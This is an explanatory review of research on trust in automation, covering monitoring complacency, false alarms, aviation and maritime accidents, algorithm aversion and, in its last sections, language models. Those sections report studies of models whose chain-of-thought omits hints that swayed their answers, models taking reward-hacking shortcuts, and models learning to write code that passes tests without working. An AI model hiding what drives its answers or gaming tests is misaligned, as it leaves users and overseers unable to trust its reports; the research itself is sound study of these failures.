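Neville Moray, who had helped run the milk plant experiments, objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Nobody can watch everything all the time, and it makes sense to check a reliable system rarely. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that the operator checked the system less often than an ideal operator would have.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that looking away from a manual task to check the automation costs *g* points, that the automation fails *f* times a minute on average, and that each failure costs *c* points a minute until the operator notices it. If the operator checks every *T* minutes, failures go unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average, so the total cost per minute is

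*g*/*T* + *f* × *c* × *T*/2.

Checking more often raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*g*/(*f* × *c*)).

If a check deducts 1 point and an unnoticed failure deducts 5 points a minute, the best policy for two machines would be as follows.

| | Fails every 10 minutes | Fails every 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
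| Average delay before noticing a failure | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Share of failures noticed within 2 minutes | 100% | 10% |
| Total cost per minute | 1 point | 0.1 points |

The second machine is a hundred times more reliable, so the ideal operator checks it a tenth as often. In an experiment with a two-minute response limit, this operator would miss nine in ten failures and look extremely complacent. Yet checking every two minutes would make the overall loss about five times as large.

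Moray's objection weakens the usual interpretation of the 1993 experiment. Participants whose automation varied in reliability had seen it get worse, so they had a good reason to check more often. The improvement when monitoring was the only task also fits his account, because checking then interrupts no other work. The same result follows from Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation. To tell a sensible strategy from a poor one, researchers would need to know how much each check disrupted participants' other work and how serious each missed failure was for them, and then compare their checking with the ideal.

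Merritt and colleagues also find it somewhat circular to infer complacency only after an error, since complacency is then partly defined by the error it supposedly causes. Comparing how often an operator checks the automation with an optimal rate avoids the problem, but that rate is often unknown in real work.

The Royal Majesty is an easier case. The officers already went to the chart room every hour to plot the ship's position, so comparing that position with the Loran-C would have taken a few seconds. In the model, the best interval between checks shrinks towards zero as the effort of a check does. With more than 1,500 people on board and a dangerous coast ahead, no plausible estimate of the effort and the risk would justify skipping the comparison all day.

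Even where Moray is right, a designer cannot count on the operator to catch a very reliable machine's rare failures in time, because even an ideal operator will be slow to notice them.

### Drivers and doctors

Driver-assistance systems have brought this problem to ordinary roads. In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. The regulator reviewed 956 crashes. In 211, the car struck another vehicle or an obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 crashes, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

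The regulator concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use it, and that drivers expected more of the system than it could do. The crashes were therefore partly a case of abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, because the designers left drivers to monitor the system without ensuring that they could.

These drivers had little to do except monitor, but their inattention does not necessarily contradict the 1993 experiment. Laboratory sessions are short, and a bored driver can easily find a second task, such as reading a phone. Crash records cannot show how common such inattention is, because they leave out journeys on which a driver looked away and nothing happened.

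Language models can give professionals wrong advice that sounds convincing. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors respond to such advice. They randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all been trained to use AI, to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

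Doctors given correct advice averaged 84.9 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since the advice was wrong in only half the cases, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. The doctors' training in AI did not prevent the wrong advice from lowering their scores.

The trial had no group without advice, so it could not measure how much worse, if at all, the doctors did with wrong advice than they would have done alone. Some of the difference may reflect automation bias, which is the harm done by misleading advice, and some may reflect the loss of helpful advice. The trial also used written cases, so the doctors could not examine the patient again, which might reveal a mistake in real practice.

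### What reduces misuse

One remedy is to return a task briefly to manual control. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, discusses adaptive automation, a proposal to vary how much the automation does during operation in order to keep its benefits and reduce its drawbacks. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested a version of this in 1996, using the same three tasks as the 1993 experiment. Participants detected failures poorly during their first 40 minutes with the automation. Some then controlled the engine task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than participants who had used it throughout.

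Returning control to operators for ten minutes is easy, and it also lets them practise skills they may need in an emergency. But it increases their workload, so the timing matters. For example, handing a task back to a pilot in the middle of a difficult approach would be unwise.

Seeing an aid fail during training also helps. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make mistakes during training, while the others only heard that it could. The first group checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. This is better evidence than a count of missed failures because it measures checking directly. However, even the first group did not check everything, and seeing failures in training did not reliably stop people from following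 a wrong diagnosis later.

Such training could have meant disconnecting the GPS antenna in safe waters so that the Royal Majesty's officers could see what the bridge system did. The NTSB recommended formal training and equipment changes, including alarms that continue until someone switches them off and systems that compare positions from independent receivers. The equipment changes seem the safer remedy for a failure this rare, since they do not depend on an officer remembering a lesson from years before.

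A third approach is to make people decide before they see the advice. This may change their behaviour, which is a drawback when measuring reliance but the aim of a remedy. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think*, along with other designs that interrupt quick acceptance, such as making people wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation to the AI's advice did, though people still followed some of its mistaken advice.

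The designs that reduced overreliance the most were the ones participants liked least, so a company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction could end up with one that encourages misuse. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the designs than other people did. Deciding before seeing the system's answer works only if people have evidence of their own. The officers on the Royal Majesty had such evidence and could have plotted the Loran-C position before they looked at the GPS.

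## Disuse and the effect of false alarms

Operators may miss a reliable machine's rare failures if they stop checking it, but rejecting a useful machine means losing its help altogether. False alarms are a common cause of this disuse. Some are unavoidable because, when danger is rare, even a very good alarm will usually be wrong when it sounds.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a system warns of a danger that is present in 1 case in 1,000. The alarm sounds in 99 per cent of dangerous cases (its *hit rate*) and in 5 per cent of safe ones (its *false alarm rate*). In 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are safe. The system gives 99 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms are true.

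In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are dangerous, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Even a small *f*, the rate of false alarms per safe case, produces many false alarms when nearly all cases are safe. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive system with a low *f* would give drivers mostly false warnings.

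A designer can make the alarm more believable by raising its threshold, so that it sounds only on stronger evidence. Suppose this lowers the false alarm rate to 0.5 per cent and the hit rate to 90 per cent.

| In 100,000 cases | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 99 | 90 |
| Missed dangers | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 2% | 15% |
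| Chance of danger when the alarm is silent | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 9,900 |

Raising the threshold makes an alarm almost eight times as likely to be true, but the system misses ten dangers instead of one. The designer needs better sensors or software to reduce both false alarms and misses.

Overall reliability is a poor guide to which threshold is better. The system is right in 95 per cent of cases with the low threshold and 99.5 per cent with the high one, but a broken alarm that never sounded would be right in 99.9 per cent.

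Wickens and Colcombe note that designers usually choose a low threshold because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. In the example, the low threshold prevents nine misses but causes about 4,500 extra false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than 500 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is surely true when a miss leads to a plane crash and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary glance at a screen.

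This calculation assumes that operators respond to every alarm. Suppose they respond to 95 per cent of alarms from the high-threshold system but only 60 per cent from the low-threshold one, because they have learned that its alarms are nearly always false. Researchers call this loss of response the "cry-wolf" effect. Operators would then respond to about 86 of the 100 dangers with the high threshold and 59 with the low one. A designer who considers only how many dangers the alarm detects can therefore make the operator and alarm less safe in combination.

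### Compliance and reliance on silence

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define *compliance* as the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and *reliance* as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. Since "reliance" has a broader meaning elsewhere in the field, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second tendency.

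How readily an operator acts on an alarm should depend on how often alarms are true, and how safe they feel during silence should depend on how often silence means safety. With the low threshold in the example, an alarm is weak evidence of danger, but silence is excellent evidence of safety. A sensible operator would therefore hesitate when the alarm sounded and pay full attention to other work when it didn't, and a single rating of trust in the system cannot capture both responses.

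If operators behaved this way, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance on the alarm's silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this prediction in an experiment reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) and published as a journal article in 2007.

The researchers asked 32 students to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge indicated a failure in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that announced every failure and nothing else. The other two groups had aids that were right in only 60 per cent of trials. One of these aids announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

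| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to respond after a true alarm | no alarms | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

False alarms reduced compliance. Participants who received them took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Misses did not reduce compliance, as Meyer's distinction predicts.

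False alarms also made participants rely less on the aid's silence, which the distinction does not predict. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so participants could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even before anything had happened in a trial, their average tracking error was 243, compared with no more than 131 in the groups with a perfect aid or no aid. They were apparently watching the gauge when they didn't need to. The aid with misses also led to worse tracking (182), but the difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant.

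Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may lower trust in the whole aid because people notice them more than misses. Participants may also have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, which would have been sensible because an alarm sounded in nine out of ten trials and almost half of the alarms were false.

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses, but this depends on how well operators can make up for the misses. Participants with the miss-prone aid caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed. They knew it would miss some, and a failure occurred every minute on average. Operators whose automation hardly ever fails are much less likely to be watching for a miss.

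Wickens and Colcombe reached a more favourable conclusion about false alarms. Student pilots did a tracking task while an alert that was right 75 per cent of the time warned them of possible collisions. The alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses per block in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in another. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less, but their tracking and their accuracy in detecting conflicts improved.

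The two studies are easier to reconcile if the number of extra false alarms matters. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots had six more false alarms and six fewer misses, whereas the aid in Dixon and colleagues' study gave false alarms in 80 per cent of normal trials. A modest increase in false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for fewer misses, but very frequent false alarms make the aid worse than having no aid at all.

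### The silenced warning at Guam

The authorities at Guam responded to false alarms by switching off almost all of a system designed to alert controllers when an aircraft flew dangerously low. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 struck high ground about three nautical miles from the island's airport while approaching at night in rain. The system gave no alert on the controllers' approach radar. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board.

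Controllers had believed that the system was producing many false alerts. In February 1995, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced software that suppressed every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system covered a radius of only 55 nautical miles, so alerts remained possible only in a ring one mile wide at its outer edge. The FAA described the change as temporary. In 1995, its inspectors recorded the change as an "informational" item that required no action, and they did not mention it when they returned in 1997.

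The NTSB determined that a working system would have alerted the approach controller 64 seconds before the crash (FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022). That was enough time for the controller to call the airport tower, the tower to warn the crew, and the crew to climb.

The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a later account of the accident, says the agency inhibited the warning "due to reliability concerns". This is disuse caused by distrust, but the distrust was more the FAA's than that of the controller on duty, who could not have used the warning even if they had trusted it. The FAA may also have judged the alarm's reliability at the time accurately. The mistake was to suppress nearly all the alerts and leave them suppressed when the system could be restored by adjusting its settings, as the FAA did 17 days after the crash.

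Even then, controllers received about 18 false alerts a day, or more than 6,000 a year. The NTSB thought a working alarm would probably have drawn the controller's attention. That is plausible, but after two more years of false alarms, the controller might have been slow to respond.

The NTSB treated the missing warning as a contributing factor. It identified the probable cause as the captain's failure to prepare and fly the approach properly, together with the first officer's and flight engineer's failure to monitor it. The captain was tired and confused about whether a navigation signal was working, and failed to respond properly to an automatic callout from the cockpit's own ground warning system and to the first officer's call to abandon the landing. The NTSB did not attribute this to distrust of the system.

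### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had a working collision avoidance system called TCAS, which coordinates its instructions so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction, but the Tupolev's crew followed a controller in Zurich who had told them to do the opposite of what their TCAS instructed.

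The sequence comes from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerted both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev's pilots started down, just as TCAS issued an instruction for them to climb and for the Boeing to descend |
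| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to descend |
| 8 | TCAS issued a stronger instruction to climb, and the copilot again drew attention to it |

The BFU gives three possible reasons for the instructor's decision but could not determine which applied. The instructor may have had reservations about TCAS and its authority to override a controller, which is the only one of the three that involves distrust of the machine. The other two are that the instructor expected a lot from air traffic control, or did not know that TCAS would normally send the other aircraft the opposite way.

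Any distrust of TCAS seems to have been limited. The crew had spent more than a minute and a half using its display to locate the other aircraft, so they evidently found its information useful. The BFU also assumes that they would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. They may have trusted TCAS a good deal but trusted the controller more.

The Tupolev's operations manual made the choice harder because it prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The pilots had taken a TCAS course but had not practised in a simulator. Better knowledge of how TCAS worked might have helped them more than greater trust in it, because they would have realised that the other aircraft was probably descending too.

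An experiment by Pearson et al. (2016) suggests how pressure might influence such a choice. In it, 126 people received conflicting advice from a human and an automated tool about the safest route for a military convoy. Trust in the automation fell as workload increased, and trust in the human adviser rose as people perceived more risk. The Tupolev's crew faced a serious risk and had little time, but planning a route is different from avoiding a collision, so the experiment can only suggest how pressure may have affected them.

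The controller also lacked a visual alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, because work on Zurich's radar system had disabled it that night. The controller did not realise this, and nothing on the screen indicated it. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. The BFU also blamed the company's practice of leaving one controller in charge at night, since this controller was handling another aircraft at a different workstation.

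### Explaining an aid's mistakes

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

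The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the extra trust was unwarranted. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reduce disuse by making a system easier to understand. Someone who learns that shadows can confuse an aid may find its mistakes more reasonable and less alarming, but the mistakes are just as frequent, and the person may still not know whether a particular dark shape is a soldier or a shadow.

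### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

People also reject forecasting algorithms, even when using them would improve their results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts were less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm outperform the human. People also lost confidence more quickly in the algorithm than in the human after seeing them make the same mistake.

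People may lose more confidence in the algorithm because they expect machines to be perfect, but that expectation cannot fully explain why they would choose a human they had just seen do worse. Someone who judged both forecasters by their records would think less of the algorithm than before and still prefer it.

Disuse of algorithms also occurs outside experiments. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) cite Sanders and Manrodt's survey of 240 firms. It found that many firms did not use algorithms for forecasting, and that those that did made fewer forecasting errors. The survey cannot establish that algorithms caused the difference, because firms that use them may also have better data or staff.

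Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one of their experiments, participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their estimate. The advice was the same for everyone, but some participants thought it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Logg and colleagues measured its influence as

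weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 70 kilograms, sees advice of 80 and settles on 76 has given the advice a weight of 0.6. Participants gave more weight to advice that they thought came from an algorithm.

The findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants received advice without seeing the algorithm make mistakes, whereas seeing such mistakes was central to the 2015 experiments. People can prefer an algorithm at first and turn against it later, as Dzindolet's students did. Logg and colleagues also found a weaker preference for the algorithm when the alternative was the participant's own judgement, a choice that self-confidence could affect. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than other people did, and were less accurate as a result.

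Trust also depends on the kind of task. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies, Xin Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed more broadly that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and that the decision need not consider someone's individual circumstances. If either condition fails, people tend to prefer a human.

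This fits many of the results, but it does not establish whether the preference is a mistake. A patient who wants a doctor to consider their unusual history may be right that the algorithm ignores it. Rejecting an algorithm counts as disuse only if using it would have helped, so researchers have to compare its performance with that of the alternative.

### How distrust can lead to misuse

In Lee and See's scheme, distrust leads to disuse and overtrust leads to misuse. Distrust can also lead to misuse indirectly, when one person's response to a bad system changes how much another person checks.

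Suppose a technician silences the low-threshold alarm from the first example because of its false alarms, and the next shift doesn't know. While the alarm worked, silence meant that the chance of danger was 1 in 95,000. Now the chance is 1 in 1,000, the same as with no alarm. The technician's excessive distrust of the alarm can therefore lead operators to trust it too much, because they still take silence as a sign of safety.

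The accidents support parts of this explanation, but neither shows the whole sequence. At Guam, distrust led the authorities to suppress a warning, but there is no evidence that the controller took the lack of a warning as a sign of safety. In Zurich, the controller did not know that an alert was missing, but it was off because of maintenance, not distrust.

Managers can produce a similar result by forcing people to use a system they distrust. An operator who must acknowledge 50 false alarms for every true one, and has other work to do, may start pressing the button without looking, though records would show perfect compliance. People can also depend on a system they distrust, as some of Zuboff's mill workers did with a computer. But researchers have studied the effect of false alarms much more than whether ordering people to use a system makes them check it less.

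Both routes begin with abuse, in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, by a designer or manager. The manager would therefore have to reduce the false alarms, give operators more time, or let them work without the system. Training operators to be more sceptical would not help those who already distrust an alarm and have no time to check it.

### Graded alarms and other remedies

A graded alarm indicates how likely danger is instead of only sounding or staying silent. The system in the first example could use both thresholds, giving a *warning* when the evidence passed the high one and a *caution* when it passed only the low one.

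| Signal | Dangerous cases | Safe cases | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| Caution | 9 | about 4,500 | 0.2% |
| Silence | 1 | about 94,900 | 0.001% |

The system still detects 99 of the 100 dangers, but nearly all the false alarms become cautions. The operator can now respond quickly to the 590 or so warnings and check the cautions briefly when there is time. But operators may learn to ignore cautions altogether, and would then miss the nine dangers among them.

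Experiments disagree about how much graded alarms help. Wickens and Colcombe describe earlier work by Sorkin and colleagues in which graded alarms improved performance on the monitored task when a second task was difficult. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, three alert levels were no better overall than two. In the first experiment, pilots responded faster with graded alerts when the tracking task was easy and more slowly when it was hard. However, about half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a collision course, so an ordinary alert was already fairly believable. Grading should help more when real danger is rare.

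Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey (2014) found clearer benefits from graded alarms in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. Compared with people who had ordinary alarms, people who had graded ones reported more trust, complied with alarms more, and did better at both the monitored task and another task. Being able to check the raw data behind an alarm improved participants' monitoring with either system. But it harmed their performance on the other task only with the ordinary alarm, presumably because they could not tell which alarms were worth checking.

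Giving people some control over a forecasting algorithm can reduce disuse. In the 2016 study, Dietvorst and colleagues let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and paid them based on accuracy. People were more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing only small adjustments also limits the harm people do when their changes are wrong. Such adjustments would not have helped at Überlingen, where even a small departure from a coordinated instruction could have been dangerous.

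In that case, the BFU recommended a clear rule that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. It also recommended that controllers' workstations indicate when a conflict alert is unavailable, and that an audible alert continue until the controller acknowledges it. Such an indicator would also let operators know that an alarm was off if someone else had disabled it out of distrust.

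## Trusting AI systems that are trained rather than programmed

Engineers wrote the rules that the collision avoidance system TCAS follows, so anyone who doubts an instruction can look up how the system produced it. Nobody wrote such rules for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its developer starts with a network of billions of numbers and adjusts them gradually, first so that the network predicts text well, and then so that its answers score better with human raters or automatic tests. The finished model can draft a contract or repair a program, but nobody can tell how it does so by reading the numbers.

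Many of these models now also work as *agents*, taking actions such as sending emails or editing files. Like any operator, their users have reason to ask what the system does, how it works and what it is for, but the evidence on all three is harder to get and easier to misread when a system is trained rather than programmed.

### Uneven ability

A language model's good record on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another, even if the two look alike. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the common experience of seeing a model answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. Such ability is called *jagged* because areas of high competence lie next to areas of frequent error, and users cannot tell at first which is which. In a field experiment, AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks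 and worsened it on others that seemed similar.

People tend to judge a model as they would a human colleague, so someone who sees it solve a hard equation will expect it to add up a bill. According to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), these intuitions are badly wrong for AI because models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as noticing that an approach isn't working. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, cites evidence that people also form expectations of a general-purpose system from their early tasks with it and revise them only cautiously.

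People also misjudge where AI will help. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI assistance to save about 68 seconds per task, but it saved 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no difference on easy ones.

If jagged ability confuses people, errors on easy tasks should put them off more than errors on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. For some participants the errors were on the simplest diagrams, and for others they were on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, knowing they would earn 50 cents for each success.

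The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. People's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams, so their attitude may have changed a little without affecting what they were willing to pay.

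Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an odd pattern of errors as long as they can learn it. Nobody expects a calculator to be like a person, but people use one without hesitation because they know exactly what it can do. The pattern in this experiment was fairly easy to spot because all the errors fell at one end of the difficulty scale, but the errors of real language models seldom follow such a simple pattern.

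The bids also suggest poor resolution. Someone who expected the tool to repeat its record, and cared only about money, would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a fall of 20 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents. Participants may have doubted their own ability to give the tool clear instructions, which would lower every bid, but their reliance still changed much less than the tool's performance did.

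### What models know and what users think they know

Users who cannot predict the quality of an answer from past answers may still be able to judge it from the answer itself. A language model's *confidence* in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer, which researchers can often read out but users normally don't see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with people's estimates of how likely the model was to be right.

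The 301 participants each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The questions were multiple-choice problems answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. To measure how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The figure was 59 to 60 per cent for people who read the models' ordinary explanations, and 75 to 78 per cent for the models' own confidence.

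People also thought the models were more accurate than they were, at least on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues chose many on which the model's confidence was low, so GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent right. Participants who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am not sure", which is reasonable if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right. They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong. They scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with only a statement of certainty.

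Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps someone who can look it up or ask an expert, but these participants could do neither.

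The models in this study are several generations old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions, but a model's confidence is still an imperfect guide to whether its answer is right. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5 per cent. A model's average confidence may match its overall accuracy quite closely without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. An operator has the same difficulty with a camera aid whose average reliability is known but whose errors follow no visible pattern.

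Agents add a further problem because a user must often decide whether to hand over a long task before seeing any of the work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All of them were overconfident, though most predicted better than chance. Several of the leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Some models became more realistic after failures and so made better decisions, but others did not.

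### What a model's reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The chain of thought gives users the evidence they need about how the model reached its answer only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it mentions what actually influenced the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so a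 user who takes length as a sign of careful reasoning would be misled.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. How a model had been trained predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints about the user's opinion in about 54 per cent of cases, and hints that appealed to consistency in about 36 per cent.

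Users may see even less than these figures suggest, because many read only the answer. A simple keyword count found acknowledgements of the hints about 87.5 per cent of the time in the private reasoning, but only 28.6 per cent of the time in the answer.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, because it is often unclear whether a passing reference to a hint counts as acknowledging it. Planted hints are also an unusual influence, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also finds unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model uses different reasoning to justify the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not completely faithful.

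An unfaithful chain of thought can still contain useful information. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered tempting shortcuts, and 72 per cent of the episodes in which a model took one included an explicit rationale for doing so. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that models which had learned to exploit hints during training mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. A user who sees a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning therefore has good reason to look more closely, but the lack of any mention is weak evidence that the model took none.

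### Whether explanations improve reliance

An explanation that does not describe how the model reached its answer could still help users, because they might spot a mistake in the explanation. The research is mostly discouraging. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which explanations made people rely on AI more without improving their joint decisions. Access to sources can help people identify wrong answers, but citations can raise trust when they support the answer only weakly.

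Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve. The AI's answers were right for four problems and wrong for the other four. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The last column here is derived from the paper's figures.

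| What participants saw with the answer | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 60% | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 56% | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 58% | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 60% | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. People who saw full reasoning made as many correct judgements as those who saw two-sided arguments. Full reasoning mostly led people to accept more right answers, and hardly changed how many wrong ones they accepted. People who saw no explanation were the most likely to be mistaken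 when they accepted an answer (47 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for two-sided arguments).

Each group had only 25 people, so the gap between 54 and 60 per cent could easily be due to chance. Two-sided arguments are still the most promising of these designs, because only they noticeably reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted. They are also suitable when a model's explanations of its own reasoning are unreliable, since the user can weigh the arguments without believing that either describes what happened inside the model.

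People's attitudes also affect how they respond to an explanation. *Critical or Compliant?* cites evidence that people with a favourable attitude to AI rely on it too much, and that attitudes are a better predictor of who will detect errors than demographic characteristics are.

### Published rules and actual conduct

The designers of a lane-keeping system decide what it should do and build it to do that, whereas the developer of a language model has to train it towards the intended behavior using scores. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If a model is being trained to write code, and a program that only passes the tests scores as well as one that works, the model may learn to write programs that pass the tests but do not work.

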